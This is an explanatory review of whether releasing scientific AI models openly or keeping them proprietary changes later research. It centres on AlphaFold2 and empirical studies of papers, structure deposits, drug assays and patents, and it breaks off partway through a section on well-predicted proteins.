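# Open and proprietary release of scientific AI models: the evidence on later research

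## What open and proprietary release mean, and how follow-on research is measured

Scientific AI models learn from research data to predict things that scientists would otherwise have to measure or calculate slowly, such as the shape of a molecule, next week's weather or the stability of a new material. Some developers publish the program and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run it, while others publish a description but keep the model private. That choice may affect follow-on research, which is other people's work that uses or builds on an earlier result, tool or dataset. The best-studied examples are models that predict protein structures, from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off.

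### Proteins and structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of which almost all living things use the same twenty kinds. Genes set the order of the amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, because other molecules bind to it only where they fit. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) give the example of HIV in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. The virus needs an enzyme, HIV-1 protease, to replicate. Structural biologists first reported the enzyme's shape in 1989, chemists designed molecules to block its binding site, and US regulators approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in 1995.

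Working out a protein's structure in the laboratory takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s researchers have placed about 130,000 distinct protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, while cheap gene sequencing has filled databases with hundreds of millions of amino acid sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acid positions in human proteins.

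Structure predictors try to compute a protein's three-dimensional structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known, AlphaFold2. It takes in a protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and, where they exist, the structures of a few similar proteins. The related sequences help because amino acids that sit close together in the folded chain tend to change together as the protein evolves. Accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold2 outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, and a score for each amino acid that estimates how reliable its position is.

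DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the Protein Data Bank, an open resource, so the model is a case of follow-on research. A prediction for a chain of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor. CASP is a blind contest in which entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best entry.

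### The parts of a release

A developer can publish some parts of a model and hold back the rest, and each part is good for something different.

| Part | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|
| Paper or technical report | Read the claims and, if the method is there in enough detail, try to rebuild the model |
| Web server | Send in a sequence and get a prediction back, within the owner's limits |
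| Published predictions | Look up results for the cases the owner chose to run |
| Code for running the model | Check how the method works; it makes no useful predictions without weights |
| Weights | With the running code, use the model privately on any input, or adapt it by further training |
| Training code | Retrain the model or alter its design, given data and enough computing power |
| Training data | Check what the model had already seen before its tests; with the training code, retrain it from scratch |

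*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into seventeen components and distinguishes completeness, which depends on which components the developer has released, from openness, which depends on what each component's licence permits. A developer could publish everything, including the training data, and still forbid commercial use, which would make the release complete but not open. Much more often, developers release the weights for free under a permissive licence but don't release the training data. White and colleagues prefer to call such models "open-weight" and to keep "open source" for a stricter standard, which almost no models meet. When Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open AI releases, none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

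People debating the release of scientific models usually use a looser scale. In an open release, anyone may download, use and modify the code and weights, including for commercial purposes. A restricted release may offer the model only through a web server, share the weights only on request, or carry a non-commercial licence, which allows research but bars use in developing or selling products. In a proprietary release, the owner keeps the model, and outsiders can at most read a report or buy access.

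AlphaFold2 is at the open end because DeepMind published its code and weights in 2021, and both now carry licences that allow commercial use. AlphaFold3 (2024), which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, is a restricted release, although DeepMind has since moved its code from a non-commercial licence to a permissive one. IsoDDE, a drug-design system that Isomorphic Labs announced in February 2026, is proprietary. The company published a 27-page report, which offers little insight into how to achieve similar results, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

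Even AlphaFold2 was less open at first than its reputation suggests. The Galaxy Project keeps an early copy of DeepMind's instructions that limits the weights to non-commercial use. A drug company could therefore study the code but had no right to run DeepMind's weights in its own commercial programme. The current terms, listed on NVIDIA's model page *deepmind / alphafold2*, no longer include this limit.

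DeepMind did not publish the training code either. Outsiders who wanted to retrain AlphaFold2 had to assemble the data and write their own code, which they named OpenFold. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes a replication in which they trained the model on 44 high-end processors and reached a mean accuracy score of 73.8, against 74.6 for the original, a difference well within the margin of error. Part of AlphaFold2's training data consists of structures predicted by an earlier version of the model. Training that version from scratch would have cost too much, so they generated the structures with DeepMind's released weights. Weights alone are therefore not enough to retrain a model, but they can make retraining much cheaper.

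AlphaFold2's published predictions should be considered separately from its code and weights. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened the AlphaFold Database with about 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later expanded it to more than 200 million. A biologist who looks up a protein there needs neither the code nor the weights. DeepMind could have published the database while keeping the model secret, so some of what people credit to AlphaFold2's openness would presumably have happened anyway.

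### Counting follow-on research

Citations are the easiest measure to count but probably the worst guide to how much a model is used. Many papers cite a model only as background or as a baseline that their own model outperforms. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) separated such mentions from real use of foundation models, which are large pretrained models that scientists can reuse for many tasks. They found that citation counts overstated adoption by 160%, meaning that a count would report 260 papers for every 100 that used a model.

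Dividing citation counts by 2.6 would not make them a reliable measure of use, because researchers also use tools without citing them. The hosts of the AlphaFold Database ask users to cite one or more of three papers, but by 2024 only about 2% of the protein papers that Hill and Stein examined cited any of them. Hill and Stein suspect that many users ignore the request. The main AlphaFold2 paper still has more than 47,000 citations, many from computer scientists working on similar algorithms.

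A second approach counts papers on a given protein or gene, regardless of what they cite. This includes researchers who used the tool without mentioning it, but also everyone else who works on that protein. The analyst must also decide how to count papers that cover several proteins. For example, one study of how sperm and egg fuse appears under eight proteins in SwissProt, the expert-curated protein database that Hill and Stein used. The analyst can count it as a full paper for each protein, count it as an eighth of a paper for each, or exclude it by keeping only papers on a single protein. Because 43% of the papers in their data link to more than one protein, Hill and Stein ran their analysis all three ways. Curation is also slow, and when they downloaded the database in late 2025, it held almost nothing from that year.

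Deposits in the Protein Data Bank measure laboratory work more directly, because journals require them. But a deposit can stay confidential for up to a year, and a single team sometimes deposits hundreds of near-identical structures in a day. Removing such duplicates cut Hill and Stein's starting set from 234,092 structures to 171,605. A fall in deposits could also be a sign of success, if a good predictor makes some experiments unnecessary.

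To measure drug research, Hill and Stein counted assays, which are experiments that test whether candidate molecules act on a protein. They used ChEMBL, a public database that draws mainly on published papers and patents, but drug companies leave much of their testing unpublished. This gap matters especially for questions about openness, because companies are the users that a non-commercial licence excludes. If AlphaFold2's present terms led firms to run thousands of extra assays in private, few of them would appear in ChEMBL. Patents are also an incomplete record, because firms keep some inventions as trade secrets. They appear with a delay, and a firm has little reason to mention in a patent that an AI model helped early in the project.

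Download and user counts are available quickly and look impressive. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold Database. Such counts don't measure whether that use led to a discovery.

Adapted models, which others make by training the original further or altering it, are much better evidence that somebody built on the work. But hardly anyone outside the original developer can adapt a model without its weights, so this measure almost inevitably favours open release. Restricted models lead other researchers to build independent copies instead. These are follow-on research too, though part of the effort goes into rediscovering what the first developer already knew.

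### Comparing groups before and after

A rise in any measure of follow-on research after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it, because most fields of science grow anyway. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by the release with the change in an unaffected group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists publish 100 papers a year on proteins of unknown structure and 1,000 a year on proteins of known structure. A predictor then supplies structures for all of them. Three years later, the yearly counts are 130 and 1,100. The predictor added almost no information about the proteins whose structures were already known, so their 10% growth serves as an estimate of what would have happened without it. At that rate, papers on the other proteins would have risen to 110 a year. They rose to 130,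 a relative rise of about 18% (130 / 110 ≈ 1.18).

The calculation compares growth rates because raw gains would make the predictor look harmful. The unknown proteins gained 30 papers and the known ones gained 100. Hill and Stein faced the same imbalance in real data. Before AlphaFold2, proteins with an experimental structure had on average 9 to 18 times as many papers as those without, depending on how one counts. Hill and Stein therefore assumed that, without AlphaFold2, the number of papers on each group would have grown at the same rate, not by the same amount. Analysts can check this parallel trends assumption for the years before the event, when they found the groups moving roughly together, but not for the years afterwards.

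The imbalance is an example of selection, meaning that the groups already differed before the event being studied. Biologists had studied some proteins first because those proteins mattered more or were easier to work with. Selection among laboratories is harder to deal with. If well-funded laboratories adopt a new model first and then publish more, either the model or the funding may be the cause. A difference-in-differences comparison can account for a constant gap between stronger and weaker laboratories, but not for one that was already growing before the model was adopted.

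The method also cannot distinguish extra papers from papers that scientists have moved from one group of proteins to the other, and checking earlier trends will not reveal this problem. In the invented example, there would have been 110 papers on unknown proteins and 1,100 on known ones without the predictor, or 1,210 in all. If the predictor leads to 20 extra papers on unknown proteins, the counts become 130 and 1,100, the total rises to 1,230, and the method gives a relative rise of 18%. If scientists instead move 20 papers from known proteins to unknown ones, the counts become 130 and 1,080, and the total stays at 1,210. Papers on unknown proteins have then grown by 30% and those on known ones by 8%, so the method gives a relative rise of 20% even though there are no extra papers.

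The distortion is far worse when the groups are equal in size. If both start at 100 papers and would have reached 110, moving 20 papers from one to the other leaves them at 130 and 90, a relative rise of 44%. A relative rise alone therefore does not show that science as a whole produced more. Redirected effort can still be valuable, since a field may have spent too long on familiar proteins.

### The tool and its openness

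The effect of a tool's openness differs from the effect of the tool itself, because it depends on what would have happened under different release terms. To extend the invented example, suppose there are 1,230 papers a year with open release of the predictor, but there would have been 1,222 with a version for paying subscribers and 1,210 with no predictor. The tool's effect is 1,230 − 1,210 = 20 papers a year, and the effect of openness is 1,230 − 1,222 = 8.

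Researchers can count the 1,230 directly and estimate the 1,210 from a good comparison between groups. They cannot get the 1,222 from the data, because developers almost never release the same model both ways. Hill and Stein's design has this limit. It compares proteins that gained a structure with proteins that already had one, and every researcher got the predictions for both groups on the same terms. Even if the design isolates the effect of AlphaFold2's predictions, it cannot separate out the effect of free access to them.

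Comparing an open model with a closed one doesn't help much either. AlphaFold2 and IsoDDE, for example, differ in age, purpose and ability as well as in their release terms. Selection is also a problem again, this time by the developer, who has most reason to keep a model closed when they expect to earn money from it. The closed case also changes over time, as outsiders build substitutes. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that by August 2026 researchers elsewhere had reproduced and extended much of AlphaFold's work. Some of the effect of openness may therefore be to bring forward, by a year or two, research that would have happened anyway.

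The most useful evidence comes from natural experiments, which are events that change access to some research resources but not to similar ones. Ideally, the terms of access change while the resource itself stays the same. Biology has two well-known examples that predate current AI models, one involving the company Celera's human genome data and the other involving DuPont's patented laboratory mice.

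Theory offers arguments on both sides. Open access makes it easier to build on a result. Researchers do not have to pay a fee, negotiate a contract or reveal a half-formed idea to the owner, and people the owner would never have considered as customers can experiment. On that reasoning, open release should lead to more follow-on research, and to more varied research. The opposing argument is that exclusive rights may make it worthwhile to invest in creating a model, and without them there might be less to build on. In a funding announcement of 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported raising $5 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE, which it describes as proprietary. Investors would probably have offered less for a system that any competitor could download. However, the money also funds the company's own drug candidates, and DeepMind built AlphaFold2 and then gave it away.

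The two arguments are compatible, because one concerns models that already exist and the other concerns whether models get built. Counts of later papers, assays or patents are mostly evidence about the first. Testing the second requires much harder-to-find evidence about models that developers never built, or built later, because they could not have kept the models exclusive.

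## AlphaFold2: research on proteins that gained a structure

### From announcement to release

DeepMind announced AlphaFold2's winning result in the CASP contest on 30 November 2020, but for almost eight months only a few outside groups could use the model. In the announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind wrote that it was still "exploring how best to provide broader access" and asked interested researchers to send a short email. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who helped judge the contest, reported that AlphaFold2's predictions had already allowed his team to solve a structure that had held them up for nearly ten years.

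DeepMind published the code in mid-July 2021. On 22 July it opened the AlphaFold Database with about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. It added about 560,000 more in December 2021, covering most of SwissProt. The largest expansion came on 28 July 2022, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, announced more than 200 million structures in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (2022).

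Most biologists therefore went from no access to free access within about a week in July 2021. They had little time to plan for it because AlphaFold2's accuracy had surprised the field. This makes the release's effects easier to measure, since few researchers could have chosen their proteins in advance to suit it.

### Solved and unsolved proteins

Hill and Stein compare how fast the number of papers on solved and unsolved proteins grew after AlphaFold2's release. They call a protein solved if the Protein Data Bank held an experimental structure of it, or of a protein with an identical sequence, before 22 July 2021. One solved protein is part of human haemoglobin. Researchers could already look up its structure, so AlphaFold2's prediction added little. For an unsolved protein, the prediction was often the first structure anyone had seen.

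Hill and Stein started with the 570,829 proteins in SwissProt and dropped those without an entry in the AlphaFold Database. DeepMind had left out very short proteins, very long ones because they take too much computing power, and all viral proteins for safety reasons. Of the 546,646 proteins that remained, 43,855 (8%) had solved structures.

For each protein, they counted the papers published each year from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that report a structure. SwissProt's curators include a paper only if the protein is central to it and the evidence is strong, so the counts cover a small but fairly reliable part of the literature. The counts are also very uneven, and 86% of the proteins had no such papers over the eight years.

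### From a coefficient to a percentage

To compare growth rates, Hill and Stein used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. Its simplest version looks like this:

expected papers per year = exp(a + b × unsolved + c × after + d × unsolved × after)

Here "unsolved" is 1 for an unsolved protein and 0 for a solved one, and "after" is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before. Between the earlier period and the later one, the expected number of papers changes by a factor of exp(c) for a solved protein and exp(c + d) for an unsolved one. The ratio of the second factor to the first, exp(d), measures how much faster the number of papers on unsolved proteins grew.

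Hill and Stein estimated d at 0.201 when they split each paper equally among the proteins it covers. Since exp(0.201) is about 1.22, papers on unsolved proteins rose by about 22% relative to papers on solved ones. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, roughly 19% to 26%, because the sample is large. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the two groups would have diverged even without AlphaFold2.

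### The rise in papers on unsolved proteins

The estimate depends on how one counts papers that cover several proteins, and on what one means by "solved".

| How papers count | Rise relative to solved proteins, main definition | Rise, broadest definition of "solved" |
|---|---|---|
| In full for every protein covered | 16% | 7% |
| Split equally among the proteins covered | 22% | 15% |
| Only if they cover a single protein | 25% | 17% |

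The broadest definition also treats a protein as solved if a relative that shares about 30% of its sequence had an experimental structure. Biologists can often infer a protein's rough shape from such a relative. All six estimates are large compared with their statistical error.

Hill and Stein also estimated the difference year by year. It stayed close to zero before the release and reached 35 to 40% by 2024. The relative rise appeared first in papers on what proteins do, which make up about half the total, but it was only about 16%. It appeared later, from around 2023, in papers on disease, on how proteins interact and on when cells make them, but reached 60 to 100% by 2024. Of the six largest fields, only research on phenotypes, the visible traits of an organism, showed no clear shift.

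These figures are all relative, and the absolute counts fell in both groups. In the model that gives the 22% rise, c is −0.497, so papers per solved protein fell by 39% after 2021, while papers per unsolved protein fell by 26%. The 22% rise is the ratio of the fractions that remained (0.74 / 0.61 ≈ 1.22).

The apparent drop of a third in protein research probably arose because SwissProt's curators had not yet caught up on papers from the last years of the sample. This backlog does not bias the estimate if it is equally large for both groups. If curators get to papers on little-known proteins sooner, the estimate is too high, and the error would be largest in the most recent year, when the estimated effect is also largest. The flat trend before 2021 does not rule out this bias, because curators have had time to catch up on those years. One could check whether the latest years in a copy of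 SwissProt saved before AlphaFold2 already leaned towards unsolved proteins.

It is also unclear how many of the papers are extra. Unsolved proteins averaged only 0.17 papers each between 2017 and 2020, against 2.50 for solved ones, but there are more than eleven times as many unsolved proteins. That makes about 85,000 papers on unsolved proteins and 110,000 on solved ones. If scientists had written no extra papers and only switched 9% of their papers on solved proteins to unsolved ones, the method would still have given a rise of about 22% in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones.

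Hill and Stein compare AlphaFold2 to a floodlight because it spreads researchers' attention over more proteins. The comparison holds whether the papers are additional research or research redirected from other proteins.

### Other possible causes

Something other than AlphaFold2 might have drawn researchers to unsolved proteins. The groups of proteins already differed beforehand, and not only in the number of papers. Biologists may have been running out of easy questions about the most-studied proteins. In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health also started a programme, Illuminating the Druggable Genome, to draw attention to neglected proteins that might be drug targets. But a gradual move away from familiar proteins should have shown up before 2021 as well, and Hill and Stein found no sign of it.

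Better predictions for one group cannot explain the result, because AlphaFold2's average confidence score was almost the same for solved proteins (87.8 out of 100) and unsolved ones (87.5). Covid-19 research doesn't explain it either, because the main sample contains no viral proteins. Adding the 17 proteins from the Covid virus, with their roughly 1,100 papers, hardly changed the estimates.

Hill and Stein used citations to link the shift more directly to AlphaFold2. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. They conclude that AlphaFold2 was probably the main driver of the shift. The citations show that researchers used predictions more where there was no experimental structure, but one would expect this even if AlphaFold2 had not influenced which proteins people studied, because researchers need a prediction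 less when a protein is already solved.

Papers that cite AlphaFold are also too few to account for the rise. Suppose there were 135 papers on unsolved proteins in 2024, and there would have been 100 without AlphaFold2. Only about 2% of all protein papers cite AlphaFold. Even if 2.5% of the 135 did, that would be three or four papers, compared with 35 extra. Uncited use could explain the remaining extra papers, but then the evidence that AlphaFold2 caused the rise would be mostly the timing.

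Proteins without even a solved relative did not gain the most, although AlphaFold2 added the most structural information for them. In the same estimates, with papers split among proteins, the count for these proteins fell by 26%, the same as for unsolved proteins in general, so proteins that already had a solved relative fared just as well. If new structural information attracted the researchers, the proteins without a solved relative should have gained more. Perhaps most biologists could not use a relative's structure and needed one of their own protein that they could simply look up. If so, convenience mattered as much as information. The other possibility is that part of the shift had nothing to do with structures.

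Hill and Stein ran a second test that avoids the imbalance between solved and unsolved proteins. The AlphaFold Database leaves out proteins with fewer than 16 amino acids, as Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) explain in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Hill and Stein took 10,280 unsolved proteins with 10 to 50 amino acids and compared those that received a prediction with those that were too short. The two groups followed similar trends before the release, but afterwards the number of papers on the proteins with predictions rose by about 14 times relative to the others.

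A 14-fold rise is hard to believe when the main comparison found 22%, and the confidence interval for 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold. Papers on such tiny proteins are rare, so a handful of them can change the result substantially. Hill and Stein are very cautious about the size of the effect. The test does at least show a rise, as the main comparison does, without using solved proteins for comparison.

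### Experimental structures and molecular replacement

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and March 2024, and found that the rate of deposits held steady or rose slightly after AlphaFold2's release. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of this period came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Top journals kept publishing such work at about the same rate. Researchers as a whole did not shift toward proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, although the economist Jerry Qian found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

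Experimenters have good reasons to keep solving protein structures. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein in its default state, while an experimenter can capture it with a drug or a partner protein attached. But structural biologists may also go on solving structures after the benefit has shrunk, because they have spent years learning these methods and many have permanent jobs.

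Researchers did change how they solve structures. About three-quarters of the structures in the sample came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern of scattered rays. They then work backwards from the pattern to the structure. This is difficult because the calculation needs both the strength of each ray and its phase (the position of its peaks and troughs), but the detector records only the strength.

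Researchers usually solve this problem by molecular replacement. They take the known structure of a similar protein, and a program finds the position in the crystal where it best fits the recorded pattern. The phases calculated from this structure are a first guess, which the researchers correct against the data until the model matches the real protein. The method is faster and easier than the alternatives, but it needs a similar enough structure to start from. As a rule of thumb, at least 30% of the amino acid sequence should match.

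Before AlphaFold2, the starting model for molecular replacement almost always came from an earlier experiment, so researchers who worked on unusual proteins often had none. Just under half of the crystal structures of proteins that resembled nothing in the archive relied on the method, and this share rose by 21 percentage points after the release. For proteins with close relatives in the archive, the share was already above 90% and rose by only five to seven points. Among molecular-replacement structures with a reported starting model, more than half of those without a solved relative had started from an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024, compared with about 10% of those with a solved relative.

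This is the study's most convincing evidence that AlphaFold2 changed what researchers did. The shift began when the predictions came out, it was largest where they were most needed, and the depositors named AlphaFold as their source. For papers on unsolved proteins, only the first of these three signs is clear.

Easier calculations did not lead to a sharp rise in new structures. Growing a usable crystal may still be the slow step, or researchers may have spent the time they saved on harder proteins. Counting only deposited structures would have suggested that AlphaFold2 had almost no effect on structural biology.

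### Tests of possible drugs

Hill and Stein applied the same method to drug research, using the public database ChEMBL. Their main measure is the activity, a single measurement of how one molecule affects one protein. An assay can produce many activities. For example, ChEMBL lists 16,113 activities from 963 assays on the serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants target.

They found no detectable shift towards unsolved proteins. The estimated rise is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, which includes the whole range of 16 to 25% that they found for basic research. The data are too sparse to tell whether drug research responded less, because only about 1% of the proteins have any activity in ChEMBL and companies' unpublished tests are missing.

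If drug research really has not changed, a lack of suitable proteins is unlikely to be the reason. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think a more likely reason is that companies need more than a structure to begin. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which requires experiments in cells and animals. The rise in disease papers on unsolved proteins suggests that this evidence is now accumulating. In Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), Hill went further and argued that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

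Release terms are probably not the main obstacle either. Varadi and colleagues list all the predictions under a licence that allows commercial use, so a company that needed only a published prediction could use it.

### How a zebrafish laboratory used the model

Hill and Stein illustrate the effect on basic research with the work of Andrea Pauli, whose laboratory in Vienna studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her group had found Bouncer, a protein on the surface of the egg that zebrafish need for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognises sperm.

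Deneke, Blaha and colleagues describe their search in *A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81 mediates sperm-egg interaction*, a preprint posted in July 2023. They used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of the model that predicts how proteins fit together. They paired each of four sperm proteins with known roles in fertility with about 1,400 other proteins from zebrafish testes, for a total of about 5,600 pairs. The model produces a confidence score for the predicted fit of each pair.

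Two of the best-scoring pairs involved the sperm protein Izumo1. One partner was Spaca6, which was unexpected because the human versions of the two proteins had not appeared to bind in laboratory tests. The other was Tmem81, whose structure was unsolved and which nobody had connected with fertilisation. The model also predicted that all three proteins form one complex, in mice as well as in fish.

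To test this hypothesis, Deneke and colleagues disabled the gene for Tmem81 in zebrafish and mice. Only the males were sterile, and putting the gene back in the testes restored their fertility. In zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three proteins, the other two almost disappeared, as expected if each needs the others to stay stable. When the team pulled Tmem81 out of normal sperm, Izumo1 and Spaca6 came with it. The work appeared in *Cell* in October 2024, and by then the team also had supporting evidence from human cells, according to IMP's *Beginning of life* (2024), a statement from Pauli's institute.

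*The SPARK complex forms the molecular basis of vertebrate fertilization*, a 2026 preprint from Pauli's laboratory, builds on this result and describes a larger complex that includes two more sperm proteins. Disabling any one part of the complex makes male zebrafish and mice sterile.

Hill told Kellogg Insight that without AlphaFold2 such a group would have had to "wait and hope that someone else would make a breakthrough". That is probably right, but the published predictions alone would not have been enough. The AlphaFold Database held structures of single proteins, and in 2023 Varadi and colleagues still listed complexes among their plans. Pauli's group needed to run the model thousands of times on pairs of proteins they chose, which they could do because they had the model itself. A web server might also have worked, but only if its owner allowed that many requests.

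Another team reached Tmem81 independently. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* (2024) reports that the protein's predicted shape resembles those of Izumo1 and Spaca6. After noticing this, the team searched for protein pairs with AlphaFold-Multimer and predicted a complex of five proteins, three from the sperm and two from the egg. The teams therefore duplicated some work, which is a drawback of giving everyone the same tool at the same time, but biologists did not have to depend on one laboratory having the right idea.

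### What the results imply about access

Hill and Stein have no closed release to compare with, so the nearest substitute is the period between November 2020 and July 2021, when structural biologists knew AlphaFold2 worked but hardly any could use it. Their quarterly figures for molecular replacement cover those months. The gap between proteins with and without a solved relative, about 40 percentage points at the start, began to close only after the release. In the second quarter of 2021, only four deposited structures named an AlphaFold starting model, which Hill and Stein attribute to typing errors or private access.

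So news of the result was no substitute for the predictions themselves. However, this compares open release with almost no access, and a company that wants to profit from a model would more likely sell access than refuse it. Crystallographers might well have paid, since they need one prediction per protein and solving the structure is expensive anyway. Biologists deciding whether an obscure protein is worth studying would probably be less willing to pay, and they may account for much of the rise in papers on unsolved proteins.

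If DeepMind had kept AlphaFold2 closed, biologists would still have had a free alternative. In July 2021 the developers of RoseTTAFold, a rival structure predictor, also made their software open source, as Chemistry World's *Machine learning delivers ‘human genome’ moment for proteins* reported at the time. Somebody would presumably have used RoseTTAFold to build a public database sooner or later, and some of the extra papers would have followed. How many depends on how accurate a structure has to be before biologists find it useful. Comparing unsolved proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts well with those it predicts badly would give some idea of this. If papers rose only where the predictions were very good, a less accurate rival would have been a poor replacement.

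## AlphaFold2: citations, patents and the choice of experiments

Hill and Stein found more papers on proteins that gained a structure, but almost no change in the rate at which laboratories solve structures. Other researchers report that AlphaFold2's users solve far more structures than before. Researchers also disagree about whether experiments have moved towards familiar or unfamiliar proteins. Differences in what each study counts and what it uses for comparison explain much of the conflict, but not all of it.

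### Researchers who cited AlphaFold2

The broadest study of AlphaFold2's users is by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group linked to the British foundation Nesta and the Barcelona School of Economics. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, collected nearly 5 million publications, along with patents, clinical articles and Protein Data Bank deposits, from 2018 to early 2025. They traced citations to three papers, on AlphaFold2, its database and AlphaFold-Multimer. About 41,000 papers cite at least one of the three directly. Another 640,000 are linked to them only indirectly, through one or two intermediate papers.

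A researcher or laboratory counts as a user from their first citation onwards, whether or not they keep using the model. To match users with similar non-users, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson sorted people into broad bands by location, field, and earlier publications and citations. They then compared how output changed for users and non-users within each band.

The study also followed scientists who built on other recent advances. These came from highly cited papers, chosen by hand and sorted into three groups: other AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and other methods in structural biology. If AlphaFold2's users did better only because ambitious scientists adopt new methods and would have done well anyway, the adopters of these other methods should have gained about as much.

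| Outcome, relative to matched non-users | Researchers using AlphaFold2 | Laboratories using AlphaFold2 | Users of the other advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited | 45% more | 27% more | Little or no rise |
| First structures of a protein | 49% more | 44% more | Little or no rise |
| Papers published | 2.5% more | 5% more, on weak evidence | Similar in most groups |
| Citations received | 8% more | 10% more | About 5% more, not clearly different |
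| Citations from clinical articles | No clear change | No clear change | A rise only for protein prediction without AI |
| Citations from patents | 23% more | 34% more | Mostly similar for researchers, smaller or absent for laboratories |

AlphaFold2 stands out most clearly in the first two rows. Its users were also more likely to deposit a structure with a new fold, an overall arrangement of the protein chain unlike any in the archive. The odds rose by 53% for researchers and 45% for laboratories. These structures tended to be less sharp, probably because unfamiliar proteins are harder to work with.

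Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold2 as an ordinary paper in structural biology. The increase was about half as large for papers linked to the other kinds of protein prediction. But the whole effect comes from papers with an indirect link, and only four clinical articles cite any of the three original papers.

AlphaFold2's advantage in patent citations depends on the measure. Papers that directly cite AlphaFold2 have averaged 0.024 patent citations each, compared with 0.143 for other AI methods, 0.117 for protein prediction without AI and 0.075 for other structural biology. Many of those methods are older, so inventors have had more time to cite papers that build on them. After adjusting for time and field, patents cited AlphaFold2-linked papers 37% more than ordinary ones. This increase was about the same as for the other prediction methods and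 larger than for other structural biology. In the comparison of laboratories, AlphaFold2 had a clear lead over all three groups. The raw totals are uncertain because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give two figures for the number of patents that cite directly linked papers, 100 in the executive summary and 607 in the main text.

Google DeepMind supported Innovation Growth Lab's study, *AI in Science*. On the study's web page, the lab calls it an independent assessment and says that the lab kept full control of the method, analysis and report. It is mildly reassuring that the lab published the comparisons in which AlphaFold2 does no better than its rivals.

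### Why users might have done better anyway

Selection is a bigger concern than funding because researchers chose whether and when to use AlphaFold2, and those who did may have had a productive few years anyway. Even after matching, the laboratories that used it had more deposits and patents than the others. Publication counts also showed signs of diverging before adoption, so the small rise in papers is particularly doubtful.

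Ampudia Vicente and Richardson argue that selection can't be the main explanation for the extra structures, because users of the other advances showed no such rise. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that good scientists adopt every advance, but a weaker one against the possibility that groups turn to AlphaFold2 when they have just decided to solve a structure. Such groups have an immediate reason to use and cite AlphaFold2, and will go on to deposit structures whether or not it helped much. Groups that cite a new AI technique may have no such plans. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they have not established cause and effect.

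They also summarise an earlier study by Yu, *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (2024), which compared fields that AlphaFold2 affected with other fields. Yu found no increase in the number of papers, but authors who adopted the model received 8% more citations, almost the same as the figure in the table. Within structural biology, use of AlphaFold2 was associated with a narrower citation gap between highly cited and less cited researchers.

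A narrower gap suggests that a free tool helps people who start with less recognition, but doesn't show whether the price mattered. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality here, since papers may attract attention just for using a fashionable method. The two studies differ on who benefits most. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson take Yu's results to suggest that experienced experimenters are best placed to use the model, but in their own data frequent depositors gained no more than others.

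### Well-predicted and badly predicted proteins

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, follow proteins instead of people, so their results depend much less on who chose to use the model. They studied 530,495 SwissProt proteins in every year from 2017 to 2025. AlphaFold2 made a prediction for nearly all of them, which leaves no untreated group for comparison. Because the predictions vary in quality, they instead measured coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold2 places with a confidence score of at least 70 out of 100. Coverage averages 87% and tends to be higher for proteins with many known relatives.

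In simplified form, their model is:

expected deposits per year = exp(protein effect + year effect + β × coverage × after)

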